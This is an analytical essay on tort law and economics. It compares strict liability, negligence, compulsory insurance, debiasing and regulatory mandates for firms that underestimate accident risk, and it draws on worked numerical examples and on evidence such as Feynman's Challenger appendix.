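Insurers charge more than the expected loss, because they have to sell policies, investigate claims and defend their customers in court. The addition, as a proportion of the expected loss, is the loading factor. Franzoni reports that administrative expenses take 30 to 40 percent of the premium in most insurance markets and uses the same range for the loading factor. (Strictly, expenses of 30 percent of the premium imply a loading factor of about 43 percent.)

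If the insurer can observe care, loading makes the injurer more careful. Franzoni shows that loading multiplies an insured injurer's benefit from each precaution by one plus the loading factor, because preventing a dollar of expected harm also saves the insurer's costs on that dollar. With a loading factor of 30 percent, the injurer in the running example spends 4.7 on care. That much care isn't excessive if the loading reflects real costs, because an insured accident then costs society more than the harm to the victim.

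Franzoni doesn't model optimistic injurers, but the running example shows when loading makes a mandate too expensive for them. At a loading factor of 30 percent, care and insurance together cost 10.4 per round. If we count only the effect on care, a mandate is therefore worthwhile when k is below about 0.35, since milder optimists do less damage than the insurance costs. Including activity raises the limit to about 0.54, because the mandate also stops optimists from running too many rounds. Both limits are probably too low, because part of the loading covers lawyers and claims handling, which an uninsured injurer would also have to pay for.

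Loading also affects who should bear the loss. Franzoni finds that damages should be lower than the harm if victims can insure themselves more cheaply than injurers can, which is plausible because liability insurers have to pay to defend lawsuits. Franzoni's earlier argument for damages above the harm applied when the injurer and the victim disagreed about the risk, while here they agree. Lower damages would give an optimistic injurer even less reason to take care, so the injurer's optimism is a reason to raise damages while the cost of insurance is a reason to lower them.

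Compulsory insurance can remove the need to mandate a precaution when insurers have enough data to price the risk, can observe care and reward it with lower premiums, and can cover nearly all of the harm. To enforce a precaution, a regulator must also be able to observe it, but doesn't have to price the remaining risk. The regulator only needs to know that the precaution is worth its cost for almost everyone, as Logue thinks may be true of sprinklers and seatbelts.

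### Changing what the injurer believes

Insurance, higher damages and mandated precautions all leave the injurer as optimistic as before. In *Debiasing through Law*, Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein (2006) describe such rules as insulating outcomes from bias. They contrast them with rules that make people's judgement more accurate, which they call debiasing through law.

Jolls and Sunstein use consumer safety as one example. If consumers underestimate a product's danger, the law can hold manufacturers to a stricter standard of liability, so that less depends on what consumers believe, or it can require manufacturers to describe a real accident in which someone was hurt. People tend to think an event is more likely if they can easily think of an example, so Jolls and Sunstein expect a concrete account to counter optimism better than a general warning. They also suggest that outside directors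 could temper the optimism of a company's insiders.

Partial debiasing can be useful, especially under a negligence rule. If information raises an injurer's belief ratio from 0.16 to just over 0.25, its care rises from 1 to only about 1.5 under strict liability, but to 4 under negligence with a known standard and liability for the whole accident.

Jolls and Sunstein acknowledge that debiasing can overshoot. If a vivid story raises everyone's estimate of the risk by 56 percent, an injurer with k = 0.64 now judges the risk correctly, and its total cost falls from 9.25 to 9. But a realist now overestimates the risk and spends 5.25 on care, which raises its total cost from 9 to 9.25.

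Correcting the injurer's estimate of the risk may also fail to make it more careful. Suppose a regulator tells the injurer with k = 0.16 that its chance of an accident is 50 percent, not 8 percent, and the injurer responds by adding 42 percentage points to its estimate at every level of care. It would still spend only 1 on care, because its estimate of how much care reduces the risk hasn't changed. But it would now expect a round to cost 13.5, so it would give up the activity. To make this injurer more careful, the regulator would have to tell it how much each precaution reduces the risk.

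### Whether information reduces optimism

Most experiments on reducing optimism concern personal health. Weinstein and Klein (2002), in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions*, report that a few earlier attempts to inform people about their own risks led them to take more precautions, while others changed their perception of the risk too little to affect their behavior, or not at all. Weinstein and Klein tried presenting information about risk factors in different ways, but this also did little to reduce optimism. One reason may be that optimists pay more attention to information that confirms what they already think, as *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* reports.

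Information about other people has sometimes worked better. In an experiment Weinstein published in 1983, participants listed the factors that affected their chances of experiencing various events, and those who then read other people's lists became less optimistic. Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues (2021) tried something similar in *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias*. In their first experiment, 350 people in Poland rated how likely they and a friend of the same age and gender were to catch COVID-19, on a scale from 1 to 11. Those who had read nothing gave themselves an average of 5.65 and the friend 6.22. Among those who had first read an article about people carefully following medical advice, the averages were 5.99 and 6.08, so the difference almost disappeared.

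An article about people ignoring the advice didn't reduce optimism. But when Dolinski and colleagues used videos in a second experiment, only the videos of people ignoring the advice reduced it. A third experiment found the same pattern, so a regulator could hardly have predicted which message would work. The experiments also compared people's estimates for themselves with their estimates for a friend, so they don't show whether either estimate was correct. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* gives another reason for caution, because some of its controlled experiments found no optimism to correct.

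Asking people to consider the opposite of what they believe has worked better in legal disputes. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff had students negotiate a settlement as the plaintiff or the defendant in an accident case. They told some pairs about people's tendency to favour their own side and asked each student to list the weaknesses in their own case. Of these pairs, 4 percent failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the other pairs. In related work, telling people about the bias without asking for a list had no such effect.

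These experiments tested individuals, and none measured what a firm spends on safety. A firm's estimate may come from engineers, committees and managers with different incentives, so a method that works on one person might not change the firm's decision. The negotiation experiment is probably the closest to a rule that could apply to firms. A regulator could require a firm to write down how its safety assessment might be wrong, but the firm might comply without taking the exercise seriously.

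Disclosure can be useful without changing the firm's beliefs. If a firm must report its test results and near misses to its insurer, the insurer has some of the data it needs to set an accurate premium. Even if the firm remains optimistic, its level of care now depends on how the insurer interprets those records.

Debiasing makes a mandated precaution unnecessary only if the firm can pay for the harm, expects victims to sue, and learns to judge correctly what its precautions achieve. Under a clear negligence standard with liability for the whole accident, roughly correcting the firm's beliefs may be enough. But a regulator can't easily check whether those beliefs have changed, whereas it can check whether a hotel has sprinklers.

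## When does a mandated precaution do better than liability?

A hotel that has to install sprinklers only needs to compare their cost with the fine it expects to pay for leaving them out, so it doesn't need to estimate the chance of a fire. In the running example, suppose a regulator requires the optimal level of care, which is 4, and victims can't sue. A firm that takes no care saves 4, so it complies if it expects to pay at least 4 in fines for ignoring the rule.

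A firm may also underestimate the chance of inspection, and therefore the fine it expects to pay. If inspectors check half of all firms, a fine of 8 is enough to make a firm that knows this comply. A firm that puts the chance of inspection at 16 percent of its true level thinks the chance is 8 percent, so it complies only if the fine is at least 50. If inspectors check one firm in ten, the fine has to be 40 for the first firm and 250 for the second.

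Optimism about inspections is still easier to deal with than optimism about accidents. If an inspector visits a hotel every year, the owner soon learns to expect him, but she may never see a serious fire. The regulator can also set a high fine without knowing how optimistic firms are, because a firm that complies never pays it. In an example from Logue, a company should spend $75 per widget on a safety device. The penalty for leaving it out could be $100, $10,000 or the company's entire profit, as long as it is large enough to make the company comply.

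A licence leaves even less to the firm's judgement, because the firm must show that it has taken the precaution before it can operate. With a mandate or a licence, the level of care depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk, which can also be wrong.

### Comparing the regulator's error with the injurer's

Let r be the accident probability the regulator believes in, divided by the true one. In the running example, the regulator sets the standard at √(rh) − 1, as an injurer with the same belief would. At that standard, expected harm is √h/√r, so the true total cost is

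√h(√r + 1/√r) − 1.

Strict liability gives the same formula with k in place of r. The formula applies when rh, or kh under strict liability, is at least 1, so that some care seems worthwhile. The cost is the same for any ratio and its inverse, so estimating the risk at twice its true value is exactly as costly as estimating it at half.

| Believed risk divided by true risk | Care | True total cost |
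|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1 | 13.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.64 | 3 | 9.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 1.56 | 5.25 | 9.25 |
| 2.25 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 11.5 |

In this example, a mandate does better than strict liability exactly when the regulator's estimate is wrong by a smaller factor than the injurer's.

A mandate does better than strict liability when the regulator's mistake about the risk adds less to total cost than the firm's. Suppose a firm has a belief ratio of 0.16, and a cautious regulator thinks the risk is four times what it is. The regulator demands care of 9, more than twice the optimum, but the total cost is 11.5, compared with 13.5 under strict liability. If the firm's belief ratio is instead 0.64 and the regulator overestimates the risk by a factor of 2.25, strict liability does better, with a total cost of 9.25 compared with 9.8 under the mandate.

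A regulator whose errors cancel out over many decisions can still do worse than an optimistic firm. If the regulator is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the risk by a factor of four, the cost is 11.5 either way, compared with 10.3 for a strictly liable injurer that underestimates the risk by almost two thirds (k = 0.36). A mandate also does no better than a clear negligence rule with the same standard if negligent injurers must pay for the whole accident and the injurer's belief ratio is above 1/4, because the injurer then takes due care anyway.

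Whether overestimating a risk adds as much to total cost as underestimating it depends on how accident probability falls as care increases. In the numerical example in Shavell's 1983 paper, each extra dollar spent on care reduces the remaining accident probability by about a tenth. Underestimating the risk by a factor of four then adds $16 to the total cost, while overestimating it by the same factor adds $6. A regulator that overestimates the risk fourfold would therefore do better than strict liability for any injurer with k below about 0.39.

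Differences between firms favour liability. In the earlier example, half the firms would cause harm of 1 and half would cause harm of 49. A regulator that knew the average exactly could achieve an average cost of 9 with a single standard, while strict liability cost 7. Strict liability costs more if the firms are optimistic, but its cost reaches 9 only when k falls to about 0.23. So even this regulator does better than strict liability only if firms overlook more than three quarters of their own risk.

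A mandate is most promising where the regulator is very unlikely to be wrong and the same precaution suits nearly everyone. Shavell's examples are bans on driving fast in school zones and on carrying explosives through tunnels, and the requirement to pasteurise milk.

### Using a mandate and liability together

A firm that must meet a standard and also pay for any harm it causes takes whichever level of care is higher, the standard or the level it would choose under liability alone. A standard that is too low therefore doesn't reduce the firm's care, but one that is too high still forces it to spend too much.

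Suppose half the injurers judge the risk correctly and half have a belief ratio of 0.16. Under strict liability alone, their average cost is 11.25.

| Regulator's estimate divided by true risk (r) | Standard | Average cost, mandate alone | Average cost, mandate and strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 11.5 | 10.25 |
| 0.44 | 2.3 | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 2.25 | 6.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
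| 4 | 9 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Adding a mandate to strict liability reduces the average cost for any standard between 1 and about 8.7, so the regulator has a wide margin for error. It should still err on the low side, because a low standard affects only the optimists. Combining the two also preserves realists' care better than lowering the negligence standard does. When a court lowers due care to 3 for the sake of optimists, realists also reduce their care to 3, but under strict liability with a mandated minimum of 3, they continue to spend 4.

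A low belief ratio reduces care in the same way as a low chance of suit, although Shavell's joint-use model doesn't include optimism. The results he proves for injurers who might escape suit therefore also hold for injurers who understate the risk by a constant factor.

Shavell shows that the standard should usually be lower when firms also face liability than under regulation alone. Liability already pushes some firms to take more care than the standard requires, so the regulator should set the standard at the level of care that suits the average of the remaining firms. In his numerical example, the best standard without liability is $86.12. If firms face liability, have $80,000 in assets and expect a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard drops to $70, and it constrains only the few firms that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. With $70,000 in assets and a 65 percent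 chance, it is $76. With $60,000 and a 50 percent chance, it returns to $86.12, because liability no longer leads any firm to do more than the standard requires.

The standard constrains the least dangerous firms in this model because every firm discounts damages by the same proportion. If firms instead differ in optimism, the standard constrains the most optimistic firms, which are the ones that need it. A regulator that knew the risk would then have no reason to set the standard below 4 in the running example.

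Combining liability with regulation also helps in Shavell's extension, where only the regulator knows the size of one part of the harm and firms assume it is $10,000. When firms have assets of $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of suit, liability alone does better than regulation alone whether that part is actually $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Adding a standard of $70 to liability improves the result if the part is $10,000, and adding a standard of $81 improves it if the part is $20,000. If the part is $0, firms are already careful enough, and the best standard is zero.

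### When courts' standards are uncertain

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favour a standard below the optimal level of care, but for a different reason. In their model, victims always sue and the firm can always pay, but the firm does not know how much care a court will require under a negligence rule. This might happen with a new technology such as genetic engineering.

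More care benefits this firm by making both accidents and a finding of negligence less likely. If the firm can predict the court's standard fairly well, a little extra care removes most of the chance of a negligence finding, so the firm takes too much care. If the court's standard is very uncertain, extra care offers little protection and the firm takes too little. It also takes too little care if it believes courts will demand much less than they do. Kolstad and colleagues admit it is hard to explain why the firm alone would have this bias.

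Introducing a regulation makes the firm in this model take more care even if it already exceeds the regulatory standard. The firm knows that a court won't require less than the regulation does, so it rules out any lower standard and considers each of the remaining ones more likely.

Suppose an injurer with k = 0.5 thinks a court is equally likely to require care of 2, 3, 4 or 5. It spends 3. If a regulation then requires 2.5, the injurer rules out a court standard of 2 and gives each of the others a one in three chance. Meeting a standard of 4 is now worth more because that standard is more likely, so the injurer raises its spending to 4, the optimum, even though the regulation requires less than the 3 it was already spending.

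A low standard can therefore do harm. If firms take too much care under liability alone, Kolstad and colleagues find that any effective regulation makes the problem worse. Strong optimism makes excessive care less likely because the firm then undervalues both benefits of care. Their result also depends on how firms respond to the regulation, since a firm that took 2.5 as a sign of what courts would accept might reduce its care.

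### Galle and Logue on charging before or after harm

Regulators can also charge firms for risk in advance instead of telling them what to do. Scholars often prefer liability to such charges because harm is easier to measure after it occurs. Galle (2015), in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, argues that these scholars overlook the drawbacks of waiting until harm occurs. Logue replies that scholars have reached no general consensus in favour of waiting and have argued only that it has advantages under certain conditions.

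Part of Galle's case, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review, is that managers can leave before a penalty arrives. That leads them to take less care even if they judge the accident risk correctly. A manager who expects a 36 percent chance of still being there when damages are due, and is indifferent to what happens after he leaves, would choose care of 2 in the running example. An annual inspection or charge could change his decision, but better accident data wouldn't.

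Logue agrees that biased injurers strengthen the case for acting in advance. He thinks regulation can be preferable if the regulator knows more than the injurer about an activity's consequences and the available precautions, and is more likely to use that information rationally. An ordinary driver knows that cars are dangerous but may not know how much a small change in driving affects the risk. The owners of a small roadside hotel may run it well and still not understand what a modern fire-safety system would achieve. Speed limits and fire codes specify the precautions they must take.

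Logue sees a relatively strong case for liability, alone or together with regulation, for large manufacturers with enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. He accepts Galle's point about managers as a serious limitation, and notes that even a short-sighted executive would find it hard to ignore a direct order or an immediate tax. His preferred remedy is compulsory insurance.

Logue's argument about large firms relies on what they know, but well-informed firms may still misread their information. He suggests competition may drive out decision makers who are prone to bias. That is plausible when mistakes soon cost firms money. But when accidents are rare, a firm that spends 1 on care instead of 4 has lower costs than its competitors until one happens, so competition may favour it for years.

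Galle also worries that firms will lobby against a penalty once it is due. Logue's answer is a permanent compensation scheme, like those for workplace injuries, which pays victims automatically, without a new vote. The people it protects would also become an interest group with a reason to defend it.

The usual objection to charging firms in advance is that the regulator has to treat different firms alike. Galle proposes sorting them into a few groups. The Regulatory Review reports that two or three accurate categories could reduce the inefficiency by as much as 90 percent. Logue cites a simulation in which the loss with three prices was about a quarter of the loss with a single price.

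The same idea works for mandates. Suppose four equally common types of firm would cause harm of 4, 16, 36 and 44, an average of 25. The average cost is 8.3 if each type takes its ideal level of care and 9 if all four follow a single standard. If the regulator sets one standard for the two safer types and another for the two more dangerous ones, the average cost is about 8.5, which eliminates three quarters of the loss from using a single standard.

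Logue warns that sorting can backfire if firms can misrepresent their risk. In this example, if all the dangerous firms pass as safe, every firm meets the lower standard of about 2.2 and the average cost rises to 10.1. An optimistic firm might put itself in the wrong category without meaning to deceive.

In Logue's account, charges have an advantage over mandates because the regulator needs to know only the harm, not the cost and effect of every possible precaution. This advantage is smaller for accidents than for pollution. A regulator can measure a factory's emissions and tax them, but a charge for accident risk encourages care only if it falls as care rises, so the regulator has to know how care affects the risk. If the regulator gets the risk wrong by a factor r, the firm spends √(rh) − 1 on care, as it would under a mandate set with the same error.

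### Models in which consumers misjudge the risk

Some comparisons of liability and regulation do include biased beliefs, but those of consumers rather than injurers. *Liability versus Regulation for Controlling Product-Related Risks* (2012), by economists at the University of Connecticut including Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson, concludes that regulation is generally better when consumers perceive risks fairly accurately, and liability when they don't. This may be surprising, since consumers' mistakes are a common argument for regulation.

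*Liability versus Regulation for Dangerous Products* explains the result by considering consumers who differ in how easily a product harms them. If consumers bear their own losses, the most vulnerable have a reason not to buy. Liability removes this reason because the producer compensates everyone. But consumers who misjudge the risk will make the wrong choice if they bear their own losses. Liability helps them because the price then reflects the risk.

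Suppose a product costs 4 to make and is worth 8 to each of two consumers. It causes expected harm of 2 to one and 10 to the other, so only the first should buy it. The producer can't tell them apart, and the product's design is the same under both rules.

| Who judges the risk wrongly | Net gain under regulation alone | Net gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0 |
| Consumers, who see only a third of it | −4 | 0 |
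| The producer, who halves it | 2 | −4 |

If everyone judges the risk correctly, only the less vulnerable consumer buys under regulation. Under liability, the producer adds the average harm of 6 to the price, which raises it to 10, and nobody buys. If consumers see only a third of the risk, the vulnerable one expects harm of about 3.3 instead of 10. Both then buy under regulation, even though the product does the vulnerable one more harm than good, whereas liability still keeps that consumer from buying.

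The ranking reverses again if the producer is the one who underestimates the risk. The producer adds only 3 for accidents and charges 7, so both consumers buy under liability. The price conveys the producer's estimate of the risk, which helps consumers only if that estimate is better than theirs. The argument for preferring liability when consumers are biased therefore doesn't extend to biased producers.

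Formal models that include both a biased injurer and a regulator seem to be rare. Shavell's injurers lack information but aren't biased, and the firms in Kolstad and colleagues' model may be wrong about the court's standard but not about the chance of an accident. Luppi and Parisi show how to add various biases to the standard model in *Behavioral models in tort law*, but their subject is tort law.

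*Regulation versus liability* (Segerson and Tsvetanov, 2013) compares the two approaches from the perspective of behavioural economics, and cites studies of commitment devices and of how consumers pursue their goals. *Products liability with temptation bias* (Tsvetanov, Miceli and Segerson, 2021) models consumers tempted by a low price to buy a less safe product. The review chapter *Behavioral Economics and Tort Law* also covers the choice between liability and regulation. The rule that the approach with the smaller error does better therefore rests on the algebra of the running example, not on an established general theorem.

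### Why the regulator may be wrong too

Logue points out that regulators have biases too, and that interest groups can capture them. After a widely reported accident, people think another is more likely. Their alarm leads to more news coverage and political attention, which increases the alarm, a cycle legal scholars call an availability cascade. A regulator influenced by one might overestimate a risk by a factor of several, and then underestimate it after many years without an accident.

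Officials have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public may blame them for an accident they failed to prevent but rarely notices a useful activity they made too expensive. But an official who expects to leave soon may neglect the risk of a rare disaster, for the same reason Galle's managers do. Officials may also be too optimistic about their own rules and require a precaution that achieves less than they think.

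A regulator's mistake also affects every firm it supervises, because under a mandate without liability they all follow the regulator's estimate of the risk. Under liability, each firm makes its own estimate, so one may underestimate the risk while its competitor judges it correctly.

A captured regulator may set a standard that is too low. Joint use of regulation and liability protects against this as long as firms that comply can still be liable, which Shavell describes as the general legal principle. If compliance gave firms immunity, a weak standard would be worse than no standard. For example, an injurer with k = 0.64 spends 3 on care under strict liability. If the standard required only 1 and compliance gave immunity, the injurer would spend 1, and the total cost would rise from 9.25 to 13.5. Established firms might also lobby for a standard that is too high, to keep out smaller competitors,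 and joint use does not protect against that.

Regulators may also rely on the injurer's data. If a regulator relies entirely on the firm's risk assessment, r equals k and a mandate produces the same care as strict liability. Suppose instead that an otherwise accurate regulator takes the geometric mean of its own estimate and the firm's. With k = 0.16, r is then 0.4, the standard is about 2.2, and the total cost is 10.1. This is still lower than the 13.5 under strict liability, but the mandate loses about a quarter of the possible gain.

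How much this matters depends on where the firm went wrong. If it has good records but reads them too optimistically, a regulator can avoid the error by asking for the records instead of the firm's conclusions. If the firm never looked for a danger, the danger won't appear in its records, and the regulator will have to run its own tests.

### How much of the activity to allow

A mandate on care does not limit how often a firm carries out the activity. A firm that must spend 4 on care per round but owes no damages will run every round worth at least 4 to it. In the five-round example, where the rounds are worth 12, 10, 8, 6 and 3, the results are as follows.

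| Rule | Belief ratio (k) | Cost the injurer expects per round | Rounds | Net social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | 0.16 | 3 | 4 | −18 |
| Mandated care of 4 | any | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mandated care of 4 and strict liability | 0.16 | 4.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Mandated care of 4 and strict liability | 0.64 | 7.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Mandated care of 4 and a charge of 5 per round | any | 9 | 2 | 4 |
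| Licence for two rounds with care of 4 | any | 4 | 2 | 4 |

For the most optimistic injurer, the mandate eliminates the loss of 18 but produces no gain, because the injurer still runs four rounds. Adding liability reduces activity only if the injurer expects to pay enough damages. A charge or a licence can limit activity whatever the injurer believes.

This limit alone is enough for some optimists. An injurer that understates every probability by 10 percentage points already spends 4 on care under strict liability, so requiring care of 4 changes nothing. It errs by running a third round, which a mandate on care doesn't prevent.

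To limit the activity correctly, the regulator has to know how much each round is worth and how dangerous it is. If it overestimates the risk by a factor of 2.25, it thinks a round costs 14 even at the level of care it considers best. It therefore refuses a licence for the first round, which is worth 12 and would cost 9 with care of 4. It may never discover the mistake, because an activity that doesn't take place produces no accident record.

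## Do firms underestimate the risks they create?

Liability relies on the firm's estimate of the risk and a mandate relies on the regulator's, so the choice between them depends partly on how badly firms misjudge their own risks. Most of the evidence that people are optimistic about risk concerns individuals, usually students or drivers. Firms may judge risk better than individuals do because they employ engineers, keep records and borrow from lenders who also study the risk, but they may also judge it worse.

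### Do people really underestimate their own risks?

Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students rated themselves more likely to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Svenson (1981), in *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, asked American and Swedish students to compare their driving with that of others in their group. Among the Americans, 93 percent put themselves in the more skilful half and 88 percent in the safer half. The Swedish figures were 69 and 77 percent. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study with 1,203 people and again found that most rated themselves above average,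 whichever of three response scales they used.

In *Apparent Overconfidence*, Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue that most drivers could rationally place themselves in the safer half, even though only half of them can be there. Suppose half of all drivers are safe and never have accidents, while the other half each have a 40 percent chance of one every year. New drivers don't know which kind they are. After a year, 20 percent have had an accident and know they are in the dangerous half. Five in eight of the remaining 80 percent are safe, so each of them should put their own chance of being safe at 62.5 percent. Four fifths of drivers are then right to think they are probably in the safer half. To show that drivers overrate themselves, a survey would have to ask both which half they think they are in and how sure they are.

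Harris and Hahn (2011), in a critique also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, show that unbiased answers can look optimistic for statistical reasons. Suppose a disease will strike 5 people in 100, and everyone knows whether they will get it. The risk is zero for 95 people, 5 percentage points below the average, and 100 percent for the other five, 95 points above it. These differences cancel out across the group. But if people answer on a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), and the 95 choose −3 while the five choose +3, the average answer is −2.7. The group looks very optimistic because the scale doesn't record that the five are much further from the average than the 95 are. A small sample makes the problem worse, since 20 people chosen at random will include none of the five more than a third of the time.

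Later experiments have answered part of this criticism. Benoît and Dubra worked with the psychologist Don Moore on a test that rational people would pass. Their first attempt, *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (2009), could not reject the hypothesis that the subjects were unbiased. In a later paper with almost the same title, the three reported two experiments with easy quizzes, in which people ranked themselves higher than rational people who cared only about money would have. So some people do overrate themselves, at least on easy tasks, but the driver surveys alone can't show this.

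These surveys compare people with one another, so they do not directly measure belief ratios, which compare what an injurer believes with the truth. An average driver who knows the average risk but thinks he is a fifth safer than that has a belief ratio of 0.8. In the running example, he would spend about 3.5 on care instead of 4, and the total cost would rise only from 9 to 9.06. Optimism this small does not justify most of the remedies that Parisi and Luppi and others have proposed.

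People might also call their risk below average even when they estimate that risk accurately. Kruger found in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* that people who compare themselves with the average person think mostly about their own chances and too little about the other person's. They therefore conclude that they are less likely than average to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones. Accidents are rare, so this habit would make people look optimistic about them. But how much care an injurer takes depends on its estimate of its own risk, and that estimate may be accurate.

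### Overconfident executives

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for several errors. Healy and Moore, in *Bayesian Overconfidence*, distinguish overestimating your own performance, ranking yourself too high compared with others, and being too certain that your information is accurate. Optimism about accidents is a form of overestimation, the driver surveys measure how people rank themselves against others, and the best evidence on executives concerns excessive certainty.

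Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market's return from senior finance executives (*Managerial Miscalibration*, 2013). The executives also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the actual return, but only 36 percent of the ranges did. Executives lowered the bottom of the range when markets were uncertain, but not by enough, and their ranges were least accurate at those times.

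These executives weren't optimistic about the average outcome. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues analysed a longer run of the same survey and found no systematic error in the forecasts. According to Benefits Canada's summary of that paper, the average forecast and the average return were both about 5 percent. But the executives' ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.5 percent, when the actual one was 17.1 percent.

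Too much certainty can still make an executive underestimate the chance of a bad outcome. The table shows what those figures imply if returns are normally distributed.

| Market return over a year | True chance | Chance the executive expects | Belief ratio (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0% | 38% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Below −5% | 28% | 3.5% | 0.12 |
| Below −10% | 19% | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| Below −20% | 7% | 0.0003% | 0.00004 |

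An executive who is right about the average return therefore misses half the risk of a small loss and almost all the risk of a large one. If he judged accidents the same way, he would resemble Posner's injurer, who treats small probabilities as zero. He might not, because the firm has some control over accidents but none over the stock market, and engineers usually have more say than finance executives in estimating the chance of a fire. Still, Ben-David and colleagues found that executives who were too certain about the market were also too certain about their own firms' prospects.

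Executives' personal traits seem to affect their firms' decisions. A 2012 study by Cronqvist and others, cited in CEPR's *Managers are miscalibrated*, found a relation between how much chief executives borrow personally and how much their firms borrow. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate's *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008) classified chief executives as overconfident if they kept stock options in their own company long after it would have been prudent to cash them in. It found that the odds of buying another company were 65 percent higher for these executives than for others. This measure of overconfidence is indirect, since an executive might also keep his options because he has good private information. It also concerns profits, and an executive who expects too much from a takeover may still judge accident risks correctly.

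### The space shuttle and nuclear reactors

In a few cases, we can compare an organisation's estimate of an accident risk with other estimates or with what happened later. The best known is the space shuttle. *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

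Estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail also varied widely.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman based his own calculation on the engines' test record. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously perhaps 16 times, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new kind of failure. A mission took about 500 seconds, so he put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting faults that engineers knew about but hadn't fixed.

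NASA had records of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, and the range safety officer used them to estimate how often the solid rocket boosters would fail. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a reasonable failure rate for mature designs, perhaps a little below 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed flight the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

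NASA's managers had seen the warning signs but treated them as reassurance. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the boosters, although the designers had intended no erosion. On one flight the gas eroded a ring to a third of its radius. Since a ring failed in tests only when cut three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman argues that if a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through under its normal load, nobody would say the bridge had a safety factor of three.

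NASA also loosened its standards for engine parts over time. It originally approved a part for a given running time only if two samples had lasted twice as long. When turbine blades began to crack, it approved them for 1,375 seconds, the time at which it had first found cracks. About two thirds of the blade sets tested for longer than that had cracked.

Feynman suggests that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure funding, or may have sincerely believed their figure. The difference matters for liability because an injurer chooses its care based on what it actually believes. A dishonest firm that tells the public the risk is 1 in 100,000 but plans for 1 in 100 has the right incentive under ordinary damages, if it can pay them and expects victims to sue. A firm that believes the risk is 1 in 100,000 has a belief ratio of about 0.001 and would take no care in the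 running example. Feynman's accounts of the launch reviews suggest that officials had at least partly convinced themselves.

The engineers' estimate fits the later record much better. NASA flew the shuttle another 110 times after *Challenger* and lost one more, *Columbia*, in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in those flights would have been about 1 in 900. At 1 in 100, it would have been about two in three. NASA had also redesigned the boosters after *Challenger*, which should have made the later flights safer. But we can't tell from one investigation after one disaster how often organisations make such errors, because nobody appoints commissions to study managers whose estimates turned out to be right.

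The record of nuclear power is harder to interpret. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one such accident. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and the triple meltdown at Fukushima in 2011. If the estimate were right and accidents were independent, there would still be about an 8 percent chance of three or more.

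The comparison with the worldwide record isn't quite fair, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States has had one accident in well over 4,000 reactor-years. If the estimate were right, the chance of an accident in that time would be about one in five. The record suggests, but doesn't prove, that the study was too optimistic. Fukushima shows another way such estimates can go wrong, because a single tsunami disabled several reactors that an analysis of one reactor at a time would treat as separate risks. The estimate came from a regulator, so it isn't evidence that firms are more optimistic than the agencies that supervise them.

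### Why a firm might be more optimistic than its staff

Promotion can favour optimists. Suppose a company has 100 plant managers, and ten of them skip an expensive precaution because they think an accident is almost impossible. The true chance is 5 percent a year. After five years, about eight of the ten have had no accident, and they have lower costs than all 90 careful managers. If the company promotes the five managers with the best results, all five will be optimists. Founders select themselves in a similar way, since people who think a new business is too dangerous don't start one.

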